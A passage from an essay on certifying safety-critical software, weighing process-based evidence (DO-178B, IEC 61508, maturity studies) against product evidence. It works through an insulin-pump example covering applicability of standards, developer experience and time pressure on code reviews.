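The best evidence for DO-178B is the record of the aircraft that use it. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, notes that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service worldwide and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. He calls this comforting and surprising. He also worries that nobody knows which parts of the standard are responsible for this record, so an airline supplier trying to cut costs might drop an essential part.

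The record depends on what we count as software failure, because a process can be very good at preventing coding errors and still not make the aircraft safe. DO-178B is meant to ensure that software correctly implements its requirements. In most of the incidents Daniels considers, including the Warsaw landing, the software did so, but the requirements were unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. The same distinction matters for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened after Daniels wrote. In both, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

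Factors that have little to do with the standard may also explain the good record. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, thinks DO-178B seems to be effective, probably because its requirements are sound and people carry them out diligently. But he adds that the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism may also have contributed, and he fears that outsourcing will weaken them. Pilots deserve some of the credit too. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 and upset its flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

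These explanations matter to anyone who wants to use a similar process elsewhere. A new insulin pump company could follow a strict standard, but that would not give it decades of experience or a trained pilot who can take over. The good record of aviation software is therefore weaker evidence for the pump's safety than for the next airliner's.

### Process maturity and defects

Other evidence comes from studies of process maturity in ordinary software companies. Process maturity is a grade for how systematically an organisation develops software. On the Capability Maturity Model, a well-known scale, the highest level is 5. If maturity reduces defects, that would support the general idea that process affects quality, even if it were not evidence about DO-178B.

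In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) ask whether better processes remove only the easy mistakes, such as syntax errors, and leave the critical ones. They describe the existing evidence as equivocal, partly because researchers can seldom get suitable data from real companies. Using data on 7,545 defects in completed projects at a major software firm, they found that higher levels of process improvement significantly reduced the likelihood of high-severity defects.

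This is better evidence that process helps than the Hercules figures are. The researchers distinguished serious defects from trivial ones, which German's anomaly rates combine, and they studied projects over time. The result is also evidence against the suspicion that better processes only tidy up the code.

This evidence does not fully support the claim behind assurance levels. It comes from one firm, and a firm that improves its processes usually changes in other ways too. It may hire better engineers, buy better tools or learn from earlier projects. Researchers can adjust for some of these changes, but they cannot randomly assign processes to projects as they would assign treatments in a clinical trial. A defect can also be severe without being hazardous, as when a billing program loses a day's invoices but injures nobody.

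Evidence that a process leads to fewer severe defects shows a relative improvement, but an assurance level is supposed to deliver a fixed standard of safety. If a mature process cuts the number of dangerous faults in pump software from six to two, the software is better, but the pump may still kill someone.

Daniels proposes an experiment that would avoid some of these problems. Researchers would take an existing open-source program, such as the encryption software OpenSSL. One team would verify it to level D of DO-178B. Another would verify it to level C, then do the additional work for level B and finally for level A. The researchers would count the defects found at each step and measure the effort it took, to see what each level adds. Because both teams would work on the same program, differences between suppliers and languages could not distort the result. The experiment would test only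 verification, so it could not show whether developers write better code when they know from the start that it has to meet level A.

### The case for looking at the product

Some critics think that assessors should not rely on process even if it does improve software on average. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) compares how regulators approve software and baby walkers. Regulators approve a baby walker by testing it. An American standard, for instance, sets out how to measure the force needed to tip the walker over when it hits an obstacle. No regulator would approve a walker by reviewing the manufacturer's design meetings. Yet regulators approve pacemakers largely under general standards for the software process.

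Their main objection is that a process's guarantees about its products are statistical and don't extend to any particular one. Suppose a process produces acceptable pump software nineteen times out of twenty. The assessor of a new pump has some reason for confidence, but needs evidence about the pump itself to tell whether its software is acceptable. In practice the assessor is worse off, because nobody knows the real proportion.

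They compare relying on process to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. The comparison is a little unfair, since courts do convict on circumstantial evidence when there is enough of it. It works better as a point about priorities, because a court should hear from an eyewitness if there is one.

Wassyng and colleagues admit that software is harder to test than a baby walker, partly because engineers have not agreed on what to measure. They think engineers turned to process because it was easier to evaluate, hoping that layers of supporting evidence would together make a strong case. Product tests can also miss important hazards. Early tests of baby walkers checked whether they would tip over, but not whether a child would fall down the stairs, and Canada eventually banned walkers.

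Their positive example is the nuclear power station at Darlington in Ontario. In 1988 the Canadian regulator had to decide whether to license the station's shutdown systems, the first in Canada to use software. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, it required mathematical proofs that the code was correct. The operator delivered more than twenty large binders of proofs, and the station got its licence. The regulator also ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain. This time the operator asked the regulator in advance to comment on the documents it would have to deliver, and the licensing process went much more smoothly.

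They conclude that a regulator should specify an idealised process with a fixed set of documents, then judge those documents and the software without considering the quality of the process the developers actually followed. This approach still relies partly on process evidence, because the documents in their model include reports of requirements, design and code reviews. A review report is useful only if competent people actually carried out the review, so a regulator who relies on these reports still has to consider how the work was done.

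Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, is even more dismissive. In *5 criteria for credibility* (Jackson, 2013), his slides for a meeting on software certification, he describes process arguments as "delegation" with "minimal credibility". His examples include the statement that engineers built a system using IEC 61508. He considers such arguments "OK for consumers, not for producers". A person with diabetes cannot inspect the code in an insulin pump and has to rely on somebody else's procedures. The manufacturer can examine the code, so it does not have that reason for relying on procedures.

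This is a good objection to a manufacturer that offers only its process as evidence of safety. It is less convincing as a rule for assessors, who can demand evidence about the product but cannot repeat every test and review themselves.

Jackson recommends organising the safety case around the product, citing the US National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). Its panel found that developers of dependable systems do far more reviewing, documentation and testing than commercial developers, but use the same underlying methods. The panel did not believe that those methods could reliably produce today's complex systems. If that is correct, a stricter assurance level may often mean more of the same work, which may not find the remaining faults.

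### Why product evidence still needs process evidence

Habli and Kelly defend a more limited use of process arguments because such arguments expose the assumptions behind product evidence. The 400 clean tests of the insulin pump support the claim about maxDose only if the testers used the right version of the software, recorded every failure and had working equipment. A safety case without any process evidence has to assume these facts about how the testing was done, and an assessor may not notice the assumption.

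Weaver and colleagues, who also want product evidence to come first, allow for this. They normally expect the lowest-level claims in a safety case to have both direct evidence and "backing evidence" that the direct evidence is sound, such as evidence that the results relate to the delivered software and that the people involved were competent. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, likewise prefers to combine an explicit argument with the experience contained in standards. He criticises both engineers who consider compliance sufficient and those who write safety arguments but ignore the lessons in the standards.

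This defence supports only Yuan and Kelly's narrower argument, not the claim that following the process for an assurance level makes a system safe.

The Hercules dispute illustrates the need for process evidence. The anomaly counts were the kind of product evidence that the critics want, but German and Daniels drew opposite conclusions from them because they disagreed about whether the analysts had examined finished software. A dated record of which version of each program the analysts received, and which verification steps it had already passed, would have settled most of the argument.

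## First critical question: does the process apply here?

A process with an excellent record on one kind of work can be useless for another. Yuan and Kelly therefore ask whether the process is applicable to the situation, but they do not explain how an assessor would find out. Four checks cover most of what can go wrong:

- Activity: does the process cover this kind of work?
- Product: does it cover this kind of product?
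- Risk: is it strict enough for the harm that a failure could do?
- Status: is it still in force?

### The four checks

A mismatch of activity is easy to miss when two activities share a name. Suppose the insulin pump's manufacturer also uses its code inspection procedure to review the hazard analysis. Four engineers each read the document alone, then meet and log the defects. But their checklist covers mixed-up units and missing limits, and doesn't prompt them to look for missing hazards. Even a record showing that they followed the procedure perfectly would be little reason to trust the hazard analysis.

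A process standard may not cover every product an outsider would expect it to. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022) explains that in American aviation, DO-178C applies to software on board aircraft, while operators assess navigation equipment on the ground against a similar standard, DO-278. The process required can also depend on a product's complexity. The French code for electrical equipment in nuclear plants has a special route for digital devices with limited functions. For more complex equipment, auditors have to examine more of the maker's work, including how it verified the software.

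The assessor checks whether the process suits the risk by comparing its assurance level with the consequences of a failure. Under the French code, a simple device in the lowest safety class needs a certificate to safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and one in the highest class needs SIL 3. The right level can change during a project. NASA advises its software teams to record how they classified their software so that they can judge whether a changed mission calls for a different class. The pump's dosing routine might start in a phone app that only suggests doses. If the manufacturer later lets the routine control the pump directly, the original process may no longer be strict enough.

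Checking whether a standard is in force takes some judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on airborne software, *AC 20-115D*, cancelled a version from July 2013. A safety case that cites the cancelled version may still describe good work, so the assessor needs to find out what changed. The same applies to devices older than today's standards. For these, Guerra and Hinde's *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs* recommends comparing the original process with current practice to find its weaknesses. The assessor can then look for evidence about any behaviour those weaknesses might have affected.

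### The published example

Yuan and Kelly illustrate the argument from development process with the insulin pump. Their premise is that the testers used "ASTM D1585 - Guide for Integrity Testing of Porous Medical Packages" for all the tests of the pump, and their conclusion is that they carried out all the tests properly.

ASTM is an American organisation that publishes technical standards. Its D1585, *Standard Test Methods for Fatty Acids Content of Pine Chemicals* (2024), covers how to measure fatty acids in rosin, tall oil and related products, and has nothing to do with medicine. The 1996 edition called these products "naval stores" but had the same subject, so the number did not change its meaning after Yuan and Kelly wrote.

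The number Yuan and Kelly give is almost certainly a slip for F1585, because their title nearly matches ASTM's *Standard Guide for Integrity Testing of Porous Barrier Medical Packages* (2000). This four-page guide explains how to test whether a certain kind of medical package is intact, and its scope does not mention pumps or software. It is no help in deciding whether anyone ran Yuan and Kelly's imagined tests well, which include the 400 for maxDose and 1,000 person-hours of trials under the conditions of real use. ASTM also withdrew the guide on 26 July 2006, five years before the paper appeared.

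The guide could support a much narrower claim. The pump's needle and tubing might come in sterile packages, and a leaking package could cause an infection, which is one of the eight hazards. The table applies the four checks to both claims.

| Check | All the pump's tests | Tests of the sterile packages |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Fails for every test that is not about package integrity | Passes for integrity, but the guide is not enough by itself to judge the materials |
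| Product | Fails | Passes if the package has a porous barrier |
| Risk | The scope sets no levels of risk | The scope sets no levels of risk |
| Status | Fails for tests after July 2006 | Passes for tests between April 2000 and July 2006 |

The newer ASTM *Standard Guide for Design and Evaluation of Primary Flexible Packaging* would not support the broader claim, because the many things it lists to evaluate, from barrier performance to printed ink, all concern packages. Its users also have to go through the categories and select the ones that apply, so even with a suitable standard, they must decide some of the applicability question themselves.

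Yuan and Kelly meant only to illustrate the scheme, and no pump's approval depended on their example. The mistake is still realistic, because a standard with "medical" and "testing" in its title sounds right for a medical device. The experience and constraint questions would not have exposed it, because the testers could have been highly experienced and had all the time they needed. An assessor would have had to read the standard's scope to find the mistake.

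### Dropped and altered steps

A process may suit a project overall even if some of its steps do not. Engineers call dropping or altering such steps "tailoring". NASA describes tailoring as seeking relief from requirements in a way consistent with the project's objectives, acceptable risk and constraints. Each project keeps a matrix of the requirements it plans to meet, those that are "not applicable", and any approved tailoring with its justification. The responsible manager must formally accept the risk.

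The distinction between "not applicable" and tailored steps matters because a team that records both as "not applicable" can conceal a gap in the process. If the code inspection procedure includes a check of the wireless connection and the pump has no wireless connection, the reviewers lose nothing by skipping the check. But if they skip the individual reading before the meeting, they may miss faults that it would have found.

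When a team drops a step that does apply, it should show what now serves the step's purpose. DO-178C makes this easier because, as EASA's *AMC 20-115D* explains, it separates objectives from the activities that satisfy them and the evidence that they have been satisfied. The pump's manufacturer could treat its own procedure the same way. Suppose its reviewers live in different countries and exchange written comments instead of meeting. The meeting was meant to let them compare findings, and written comments can do this if the moderator makes sure that someone resolves each one. Dropping the moderator's final check of the corrections is harder to defend, because no other step does the same job.

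Tailoring the process also makes its past record weaker evidence. If the manufacturer's figures come from earlier pumps whose reviewers followed the whole procedure, those figures provide little evidence of how well a version with half the steps works.

A team can also justify each change separately and still end up with a bad process. It might cut the individual reading because the tests will catch any mistakes, then cut some tests because the reviewers have already read the code. Each justification relies on work that the other removes, so someone has to look at all the changes together. NASA requires its engineering, safety and information technology authorities to agree on the risk of tailored requirements, which makes such a conflict more likely to be noticed. Their approval is not evidence that the risk is low, so an assessor still needs to read the reasons for the changes. If the team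 made a change because it lacked time, the constraint question also applies.

### New products

Yuan and Kelly's scheme has no separate question about novelty. Novelty belongs under applicability because we rely on past experience to link following a process with doing good work. The less a new product resembles the earlier ones, the less we can infer about it from that experience.

Their scheme for arguments from historical data does include such a question, namely whether any changes have invalidated past experience. Their example is the modification of the Nimrod for refuelling in flight, which made years of data on fuel leaks from the unmodified aircraft a poor guide to the modified one. The record of a development process is historical data too, so an assessor should ask the same question about it.

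A standard's scope can include systems unlike any that the standard was based on, so reading the scope will not settle whether the process applies. Suppose the manufacturer's procedure covers "all insulin pumps". The manufacturer's earlier pumps delivered doses that the wearer had programmed, and the new one is its first to compute doses from a blood-sugar sensor. Sensor readings lag behind the wearer's actual blood sugar, so the software could keep adding insulin when the wearer has already had enough. The procedure's checklist has no entry for delayed readings because no earlier pump needed one.

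Guerra and Hinde describe a model that helps to show how much support can disappear. Developers introduce faults at each stage of their work, and each review or test then removes a proportion of the faults that reach it. If they introduce R design faults per thousand lines of code, a review finds a fraction D₁ of them, and testing finds a fraction D₂ of the rest, the number left per thousand lines is:

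R × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂)

Suppose R is 10. On the familiar pumps, reviews found 60% of the design faults and testing found 80% of the rest, which left 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8 faults per thousand lines. On the new pump, many of the faults concern delayed readings. Reviews find only 20% and testing finds 50% of the rest, which leaves 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 faults per thousand lines. The developers followed the same procedure and have the same records, but the new software has five times as many faults per thousand lines.

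These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. As Guerra and Hinde point out, anyone using the model has to determine the rates for each new process. For a new kind of product, nobody can take them from past projects. The manufacturer could make a rough estimate by planting a few faults involving delayed readings in a copy of the code and counting how many the reviewers find.

The number of remaining faults also limits how reliable the manufacturer can claim the pump is. Guerra and Hinde use a result from the theory of software reliability. If software with N faults has run for a time T, its mean time before failure is at least:

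e × T / N

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The result assumes that developers correct each fault once it causes a failure. A fault that causes frequent failures will then probably show up early and be corrected, while one that almost never causes a failure does little harm. The worst faults are in between and are each expected to cause about one failure in the time T. The formula assumes that all N faults are of this kind.

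With 10,000 lines of code and 4,000 hours of testing, the guaranteed minimum mean time before failure is about 1,360 hours for the familiar pump, which has 8 faults, but only about 270 hours for the new pump, which has 40. Either pump may do much better than its minimum, but the manufacturer can't show this from the process alone.

The same reasoning applies to a product that differs from earlier ones only in size. In the model, the number of faults grows in proportion to the length of the code, so doubling the code halves the guaranteed time. Yet according to Guerra and Hinde, the verification techniques that IEC 61508 requires do not depend on how long or complex the software is. A process that was adequate for a small sensor may therefore be inadequate for a large control system at the same assurance level.

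Sometimes no standard process exists yet, because committees take years to add new practices to a standard. Adelard, for example, helped justify a nuclear system based on field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture) before anyone had published standards for them. In such cases, Guerra and Hinde recommend arguing explicitly about the system's behaviour, and they mention machine learning as another technology that may need this approach.

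Novelty seldom undermines the whole argument. The pump's reviewers are probably as good as ever at finding mixed-up units, so the procedure's record still supports their review of the familiar code. The manufacturer needs more evidence for the parts that depend on the sensor.

### Certificates from other industries

Manufacturers also rely on other companies' processes when they buy components. Nuclear plants increasingly buy commercial devices with built-in software, such as temperature sensors, that their makers did not develop to nuclear standards. A plant buys only a few, so the maker has little reason to let the plant inspect its software. But many makers have a certificate to the more general standard IEC 61508, which plants would like to use instead.

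Such a certificate names the device, its version, the standard and the level achieved. It is evidence that an outside body examined the work behind the device and accepted it. However, Guerra and Hinde report that the supporting documents typically leave out the details of the development process, the developers' tests and how the certifier reached its conclusions. They also report that Adelard found significant weaknesses in the development process of a system certified to SIL 3. Adelard sells assessments of this kind, and Guerra and Hinde do not name the system or say how often such weaknesses are found. Their report is therefore evidence that certifiers can miss significant weaknesses, but not that they often do.

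Even when the certifier did its job well, its conclusions depend on assumptions about how the buyer will use the device. For example, to calculate the proportion of safe failures, it must assume what the safe state is. Suppose the insulin pump's manufacturer buys a motor controller certified for factory machines, which stops the motor whenever it detects a fault. Stopping a factory machine usually protects the people near it. Stopping the insulin pump prevents an overdose but can cause an underdose, which is also on the list of hazards. The certifier will also have assumed a range of operating temperatures, which may not include those inside a parked car in summer.

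Under the "proven in use" route in IEC 61508, a maker can get a device certified on its good record in operation rather than on how it was developed. The French code does not accept such certificates for simple devices. Swedish operators would generally find them more useful than certificates based on the development process, because these operators put the most weight on operating experience. A good operating record may be excellent evidence about a device, but it does not support the premise that the developers followed a standard process.

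Guerra, Hinde and Phillips compared how six countries treat IEC 61508 certificates for commercial devices in nuclear plants:

| Country | What the certificate contributes |
|---|---|
| Finland | With the safety manual, usually enough support for ordinary devices in safety-related uses; critical or customised ones also require an assessment of the supplier |
| Sweden | No formal role, but makers of certified devices have more information ready |
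| United Kingdom | Neither necessary nor sufficient |
| France | Counts for simple devices if its level matches the safety class, together with an audit |
| Canada | Helps with an assessment that must also cover the particular use |
| United States | Not part of current practice, but under discussion |

The Swedish entry is based on discussions with experts from one plant. No one in the industries studied, nuclear or otherwise, relied on a certificate without some further review.

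The United States has since moved towards relying more on certificates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*, which the Federal Register announced in November 2022, endorses an industry method for using them. The certificate counts only towards dependability, so the plant still has to verify other characteristics, such as whether a sensor is accurate enough for its purpose. The method also requires industry representatives to observe regularly how accreditors approve the certifiers, which gives buyers some evidence about the certifiers' own process.

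Aviation has a stricter rule for components that move between products. If a company reuses a component from a certified aircraft on a new one, it normally has to start certification again. A supplier can avoid some of this work by getting its software accepted as a reusable component. The supplier then has to document which DO-178C objectives it has already satisfied, any restrictions on use, and what the next user still has to do. The pump's manufacturer could ask the motor controller's maker for a similar list, then explain in its safety case how the pump meets each condition.

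## Second critical question: are the developers experienced enough?

Even a suitable process leaves the hardest decisions to the people who carry it out. In a hazard and operability study, for example, which is a standard technique for finding hazards, a team asks what would happen if each part of a design deviated in ways suggested by guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". For the insulin pump's blood-sugar sensor, "less" means a reading below the true value. One team might write "faulty sensor" and move on. Another might include a nurse who knows that sleeping on a working sensor can cause false low readings, which would make the pump hold back insulin that the wearer needs.

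Both teams followed the procedure and filled in every row of the form, but only the second found this hazard. Yuan and Kelly therefore hold that individual skill and experience affect quality "irrespective of the process used". They do not say what kind of experience counts or how much is enough.

### Four kinds of experience

A safety case that calls someone experienced could mean any of four things:

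| Kind | Someone who has it | What the same person may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work | A programmer with fifteen years in billing software | Any contact with safety-critical code |
| Experience of the technique | An engineer who has led forty hazard studies for chemical plants | Knowledge of diabetes |
| Knowledge of the application | A diabetes nurse | The ability to read code |
| Demonstrated competence | A recent graduate who found most of the faults planted in a trial review | Experience of how pumps fail in use |

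Companies can also lack one kind of experience, like the C-130J supplier that was new to safety-critical work. Ul Muram and colleagues give an example involving a specific technique. A safety case relies on the competence of the staff who did the model checking (an automated search through the possible states of a system), but they had no training in formal methods, so they could have missed design faults even if they were good at other work.

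Research on memory helps explain why experience transfers poorly. In a 1981 experiment by McKeithen and colleagues, programmers studied a 31-line program for two minutes and then tried to write it down. Experts recalled about three times as many lines as novices. When the researchers scrambled the order of the lines, most of that advantage disappeared. The experts seem to have learned patterns that occur in real programs, which would not help with material that lacks them.

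### Do more years mean better code?

In *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, Dieste, Aranda and colleagues tested 126 programmers at four companies and three universities. After some training, each had two hours to write a small program that either steered a vehicle around obstacles on a grid or scored a game of bowling. The researchers then ran prepared tests on the code and measured quality as the percentage of checks that passed, counting only the parts of the task that the programmer had tackled.

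Among the professionals, average quality hardly changed with experience:

| Overall programming experience | Professionals | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 5 | 59% |
| 2 to 5 years | 20 | 61% |
| 5 to 10 years | 29 | 63% |
| Over 10 years | 15 | 54% |

The researchers also estimated the effect of each kind of experience while adjusting for the others. Each year of programming at university was associated with an increase in quality of 3.6 percentage points. The increase for each year in industry was only 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Holding a computer science degree and already using the programming environment chosen for the experiment were each associated with a difference of 18 to 19 points. Dieste and colleagues suggest that students improve because their courses set steadily harder tasks, while much professional work is routine.

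They conclude that years of experience cannot predict performance at all, which is a little too strong. The 95% confidence interval for a year in industry runs from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 3.1, so ten years could still add about 30 points. It also overlaps the interval for a year at university, which runs from a gain of 1.2 points to a gain of 6.0.

A separate analysis suggests that early experience in industry does matter. Among programmers given an ordinary specification without a detailed breakdown of the task, those with less than about seven months in industry averaged 19%, against 56% for the rest. Only 17 people were in the less experienced group, so the exact cut-off means little.

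Peitek, Mucke and colleagues (2023), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, studied how well people read code, which is closer to a code review. Their 37 participants, 27 of them students, had an hour to work through up to 32 short Java programs. They read each program until they understood it, then saw an input and had to work out the output. The researchers scored them on correct answers per minute and correlated the scores with various measures of experience:

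| Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Participant's own comparison with peers | 0.59 |
| Weekly hours of code review (professionals only) | 0.47 |
| Number of programming languages known | 0.42 |
| Years of programming | 0.15 |
| Weekly hours of programming (professionals only) | 0.06 |

With 37 people, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.45. The self-ratings did well, but the participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating, unlike a reviewer whose employer needs a pump approved. The figure for code review is more useful to an assessor, although the researchers warn that it may be too high because their tasks resemble code review.

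Two broader works report no clear link between developers' years of experience and their performance. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) found no noticeable difference in rate of production or defects between developers with many years of experience and those with few. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review of earlier evidence, cites a study by Sonnentag in which years of experience did not correlate with professionals' performance, and suggests that after the first several years, differences between individuals probably matter more than differences in experience.

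Some older experiments found that experience had large benefits. In one from 1985, programmers with around 11,000 hours of practice recognised valid code about 25% faster than people with 200 hours, and made 40% fewer errors. These results are compatible with the newer ones. Professionals do much better than beginners, but a safety case usually has to distinguish between professionals.

### When experience doesn't transfer

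Experience can even be a disadvantage when a process requires an unfamiliar technique. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (2020) compared test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks, with the more familiar practice of writing the code first. The more experience the professionals had, the more the quality of their work dropped when they wrote the tests first. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation, but it suggests that a manufacturer introducing a new process takes a risk if it relies on its senior staff to make the process work.

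Some experience carries over from one technique to another. The 2015 review describes professionals who benefited from code reading though their experience was mostly in functional testing, which means running a program and comparing its results with the specification.

Skill may also cause readers to miss errors. In the experiment by Peitek and colleagues, the better performers looked at fewer parts of the code and returned to them less often. This saves time when the aim is to understand a program, but a code review is supposed to find the one wrong line. The researchers cite earlier work in which experts missed obvious syntax errors that novices consistently noticed. This is a reason to keep the checklist for the pump's dosing routine, even when all four reviewers are experts.

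Most of this research concerns general experience. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) examined 63 studies that took participants' experience into account, only ten of which focused on experience with the specific task. Dieste and colleagues chose problems from outside the programmers' usual fields to separate programming experience from knowledge of the application. Their results don't show whether ten years of work on insulin pumps make someone better at reviewing pump software, though they probably help at least a little.

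### What a CV can establish

Suppose the manufacturer submits four CVs showing that the reviewers of the dosing routine have 6, 9, 14 and 22 years of experience. This is reasonable evidence that none of them is a beginner, but it does little to show that they are better than other professionals. Nor is the reviewer with 22 years necessarily the best of the four.

Other parts of a CV may be more informative. Developers with a relevant degree tended to write better code in the study by Dieste and colleagues, and a list of past projects can show whether someone has worked on medical devices. Jarzębowicz and Markiewicz treat job history as evidence of knowledge of the field, and diplomas, courses and certificates as evidence of technical competence.

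A CV shows what someone worked on, but not how well they did it. Two engineers could both truthfully write "Reviewed software for three infusion pumps" even if one found every serious fault and the other contributed nothing.

### What standards require

IEC 61508 at first only recommended that staff be competent, but later required it. As *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* (2013) explains, people must have "appropriate competence" for their specific duties, and the company must consider each person's responsibilities and the supervision they need. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* add that a company's procedures must cover refreshing, updating and reassessing competence, so a certificate from ten years ago is not enough by itself.

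Guidance for IEC 61511, a related standard for industries such as chemicals, sets out the work in four steps. The company identifies the skills and knowledge that each activity needs, defines the level required, assesses its people against that level, and deals with any shortfall. The order matters because if the pump's manufacturer chose the reviewers first, it could write the requirements to fit the staff it already had.

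For the review of the dosing routine, an assessor could reasonably ask to see:

- the skills required for this review, with the date when the manufacturer wrote them down
- the names of the people who actually took part, including any substitutes
- similar reviews that each person has done recently, and their role in them
- results from those reviews, including faults that they missed and somebody found later
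- the latest assessment of each person's competence, and who made it
- any shortfall, with the training or supervision that made up for it

Few companies will have good records of missed faults. The manufacturer could instead plant faults and count how many each reviewer finds. Small trials are imprecise, though. A reviewer who finds 9 out of 10 planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Finding 90 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 82% and 95%, but planting 100 realistic faults is a lot of work. The trial also covers only the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. If nobody thought of a wearer changing the pump's clock, the trial will not test whether reviewers notice faults related to that.

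### How much is sufficient?

No single number of years of experience could be right for every activity. Checking units in a familiar routine needs less skill than deciding how a pump should behave when its sensor is unreliable. The *Competency framework for independent safety assessors*, from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, defines levels of competence without counting years. A practitioner knows best practice well enough to work without supervision. An expert also understands why people do things in a certain way, knows how systems have failed in the past, and can work in novel situations. By these definitions, practitioners could review the pump's familiar code, but the first routine that computes doses from sensor readings would need at least one expert.

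The threshold should also rise with the harm a mistake could do. The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, expects more rigour in managing competence at safety integrity level 4 than at level 1, but gives no formula for how much more.

The model of fault removal that Guerra and Hinde describe can give a rough answer. Take the same invented figures as for the familiar pumps, with 10 design faults per thousand lines and testing that finds 80% of those left after the review. If the manufacturer can accept 1 fault per thousand lines, the reviewers have to find half of the faults:

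10 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 1

If a more dangerous product allows only 0.1 faults per thousand lines, they have to find 95%:

10 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

The detection rate required of the reviewers rises quickly, and a manufacturer would struggle to demonstrate a 95% rate for any team. At that point it should add another safeguard, such as a separate device that limits the total dose, instead of looking for more experienced reviewers.

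The threshold should apply to the team as well as to each member. Four reviewers who each independently found half of the faults would together find about 94% of them. But people with similar training overlook similar things, so replacing one of four senior programmers with someone who knows how people live with a pump might help more than another ten years of programming experience. A less experienced reviewer can also be acceptable if a competent person supervises the work, because the supervisor can catch some of the mistakes.

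### Relying on authority

When a safety case answers doubts about testing by pointing to the testers' experience, Yuan and Kelly call this an argument from authority. The assessor accepts the work because of who did it. Pointing to the developers' experience is the same kind of argument, and the assessor can test it with the critical questions for the argument from expert opinion.

For the code review, the assessor first needs to know what the experts asserted. The four reviewers may have signed a form stating that they completed the review and resolved every logged defect. A safety case should not treat their signatures as a statement that the dosing routine is safe, which is a stronger claim. The assessor can also check whether other experts agree, for instance by asking a second team to review part of the code. Since the reviewers work for the manufacturer, the assessor also has to consider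 whether they felt free to report serious problems.

Yuan and Kelly mention an "argument from developers' experience" as a possible further scheme but do not spell it out. Its premise would presumably be that experienced people carried out the activity, and its conclusion that they carried it out properly. An obvious critical question would be whether they used a suitable process. The reasoning could then become circular, with the manufacturer defending the process by citing the staff's experience, and defending the staff by citing the reviews they completed under the same process. To avoid this, the manufacturer needs some evidence of the reviewers' competence that does not assume those reviews were good.

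The argument for the reviewers' competence could also become an endless chain. The reviewers are competent because the chief engineer assessed them, she is competent to assess them because an institute certified her, and the institute is reliable because another body accredited it. An assessor could question each claim in turn without learning anything more about how well the four people review code.

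The chain can reasonably stop at evidence that the assessor can examine without trusting another person's verdict. One example is the results of a trial with planted faults, provided that the assessor can see the faults and judge whether they are realistic. Another is a record of the faults that escaped the team's earlier reviews. The assessor still has to use some judgement in both cases, but about particular faults rather than somebody's reputation.

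The assessor should seek more evidence of experience the more the safety case depends on it. Training records and a few questions to the reviewers may be enough if the manufacturer will also test for the same mistakes. But if the review is the only protection against a fatal kind of fault, the assessor should insist on evidence of how well the reviewers find such faults.

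## Third critical question: was the work short of time or money?

Experienced reviewers with a suitable procedure still need time to use it. In their third question, Yuan and Kelly therefore ask whether there was "any time/cost constraint" on the activity. Taken literally, this question is useless, because a manufacturer would have to answer "yes" whether it gave its reviewers three weeks or an afternoon.

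Asking whether the team had "enough" time is better, but the manager who set the deadline will probably think that it did. It is more useful to ask what the limit did to the work:

- Restated constraint question: did a limit on time or money lead the team to skip, shorten or reorder any step, or to give it to fewer people?

"Yes" is still the bad answer, but now an honest team can answer "no". In the code review of the insulin pump's dosing routine, the four effects might look like this:

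- Skipped: the moderator never checks the corrections.
- Shortened: the reviewers skim the code.
- Reordered: the programmer starts correcting the code before everyone has read it, so the reviewers read different versions.
- Fewer people: two engineers read the code instead of four.

Changing the order of the work can do harm. If Daniels is right that time pressure moved the analysis of the Hercules software ahead of testing, then time pressure is also the reason nobody can agree on what the results mean.

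Hurrying through a required step is the biggest problem for the argument from development process, because the premise may stay true while the conclusion becomes false. Skipping a step makes the premise false, and an assessor can discover that by comparing the records with the procedure.

A lack of money can have the same effects as a lack of time, but it can also show up in the answers to other questions. A manufacturer that cannot afford a diabetes nurse for two days will do its hazard study without one, and an assessor might notice this only when asking about experience.

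### A review with half the hours

Suppose the dosing routine has 1,200 lines, and the inspection procedure sets a reading rate of 150 lines an hour. The whole review takes 50 hours of work:

| Step | Who | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | Four reviewers | 8 | 32 |
| Meeting | Four reviewers and the moderator | 3 | 15 |
| Checking the corrections | The moderator | 3 | 3 |

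Then the company brings the launch forward, and the manager halves the review to 25 hours. The team keeps the meeting and the final check at full length because they produce the defect log and the moderator's signature. Those two steps take 18 hours, so the time for reading falls from 32 hours to 7, a cut of more than three quarters.

Each reviewer now has an hour and three quarters. To finish the routine in that time, a reviewer would have to read almost 700 lines an hour. If the reviewers keep to 150 lines an hour, they can cover 1,050 lines between them, but only by dividing up the code so that no two people read the same part, and the last 150 lines still go unread.

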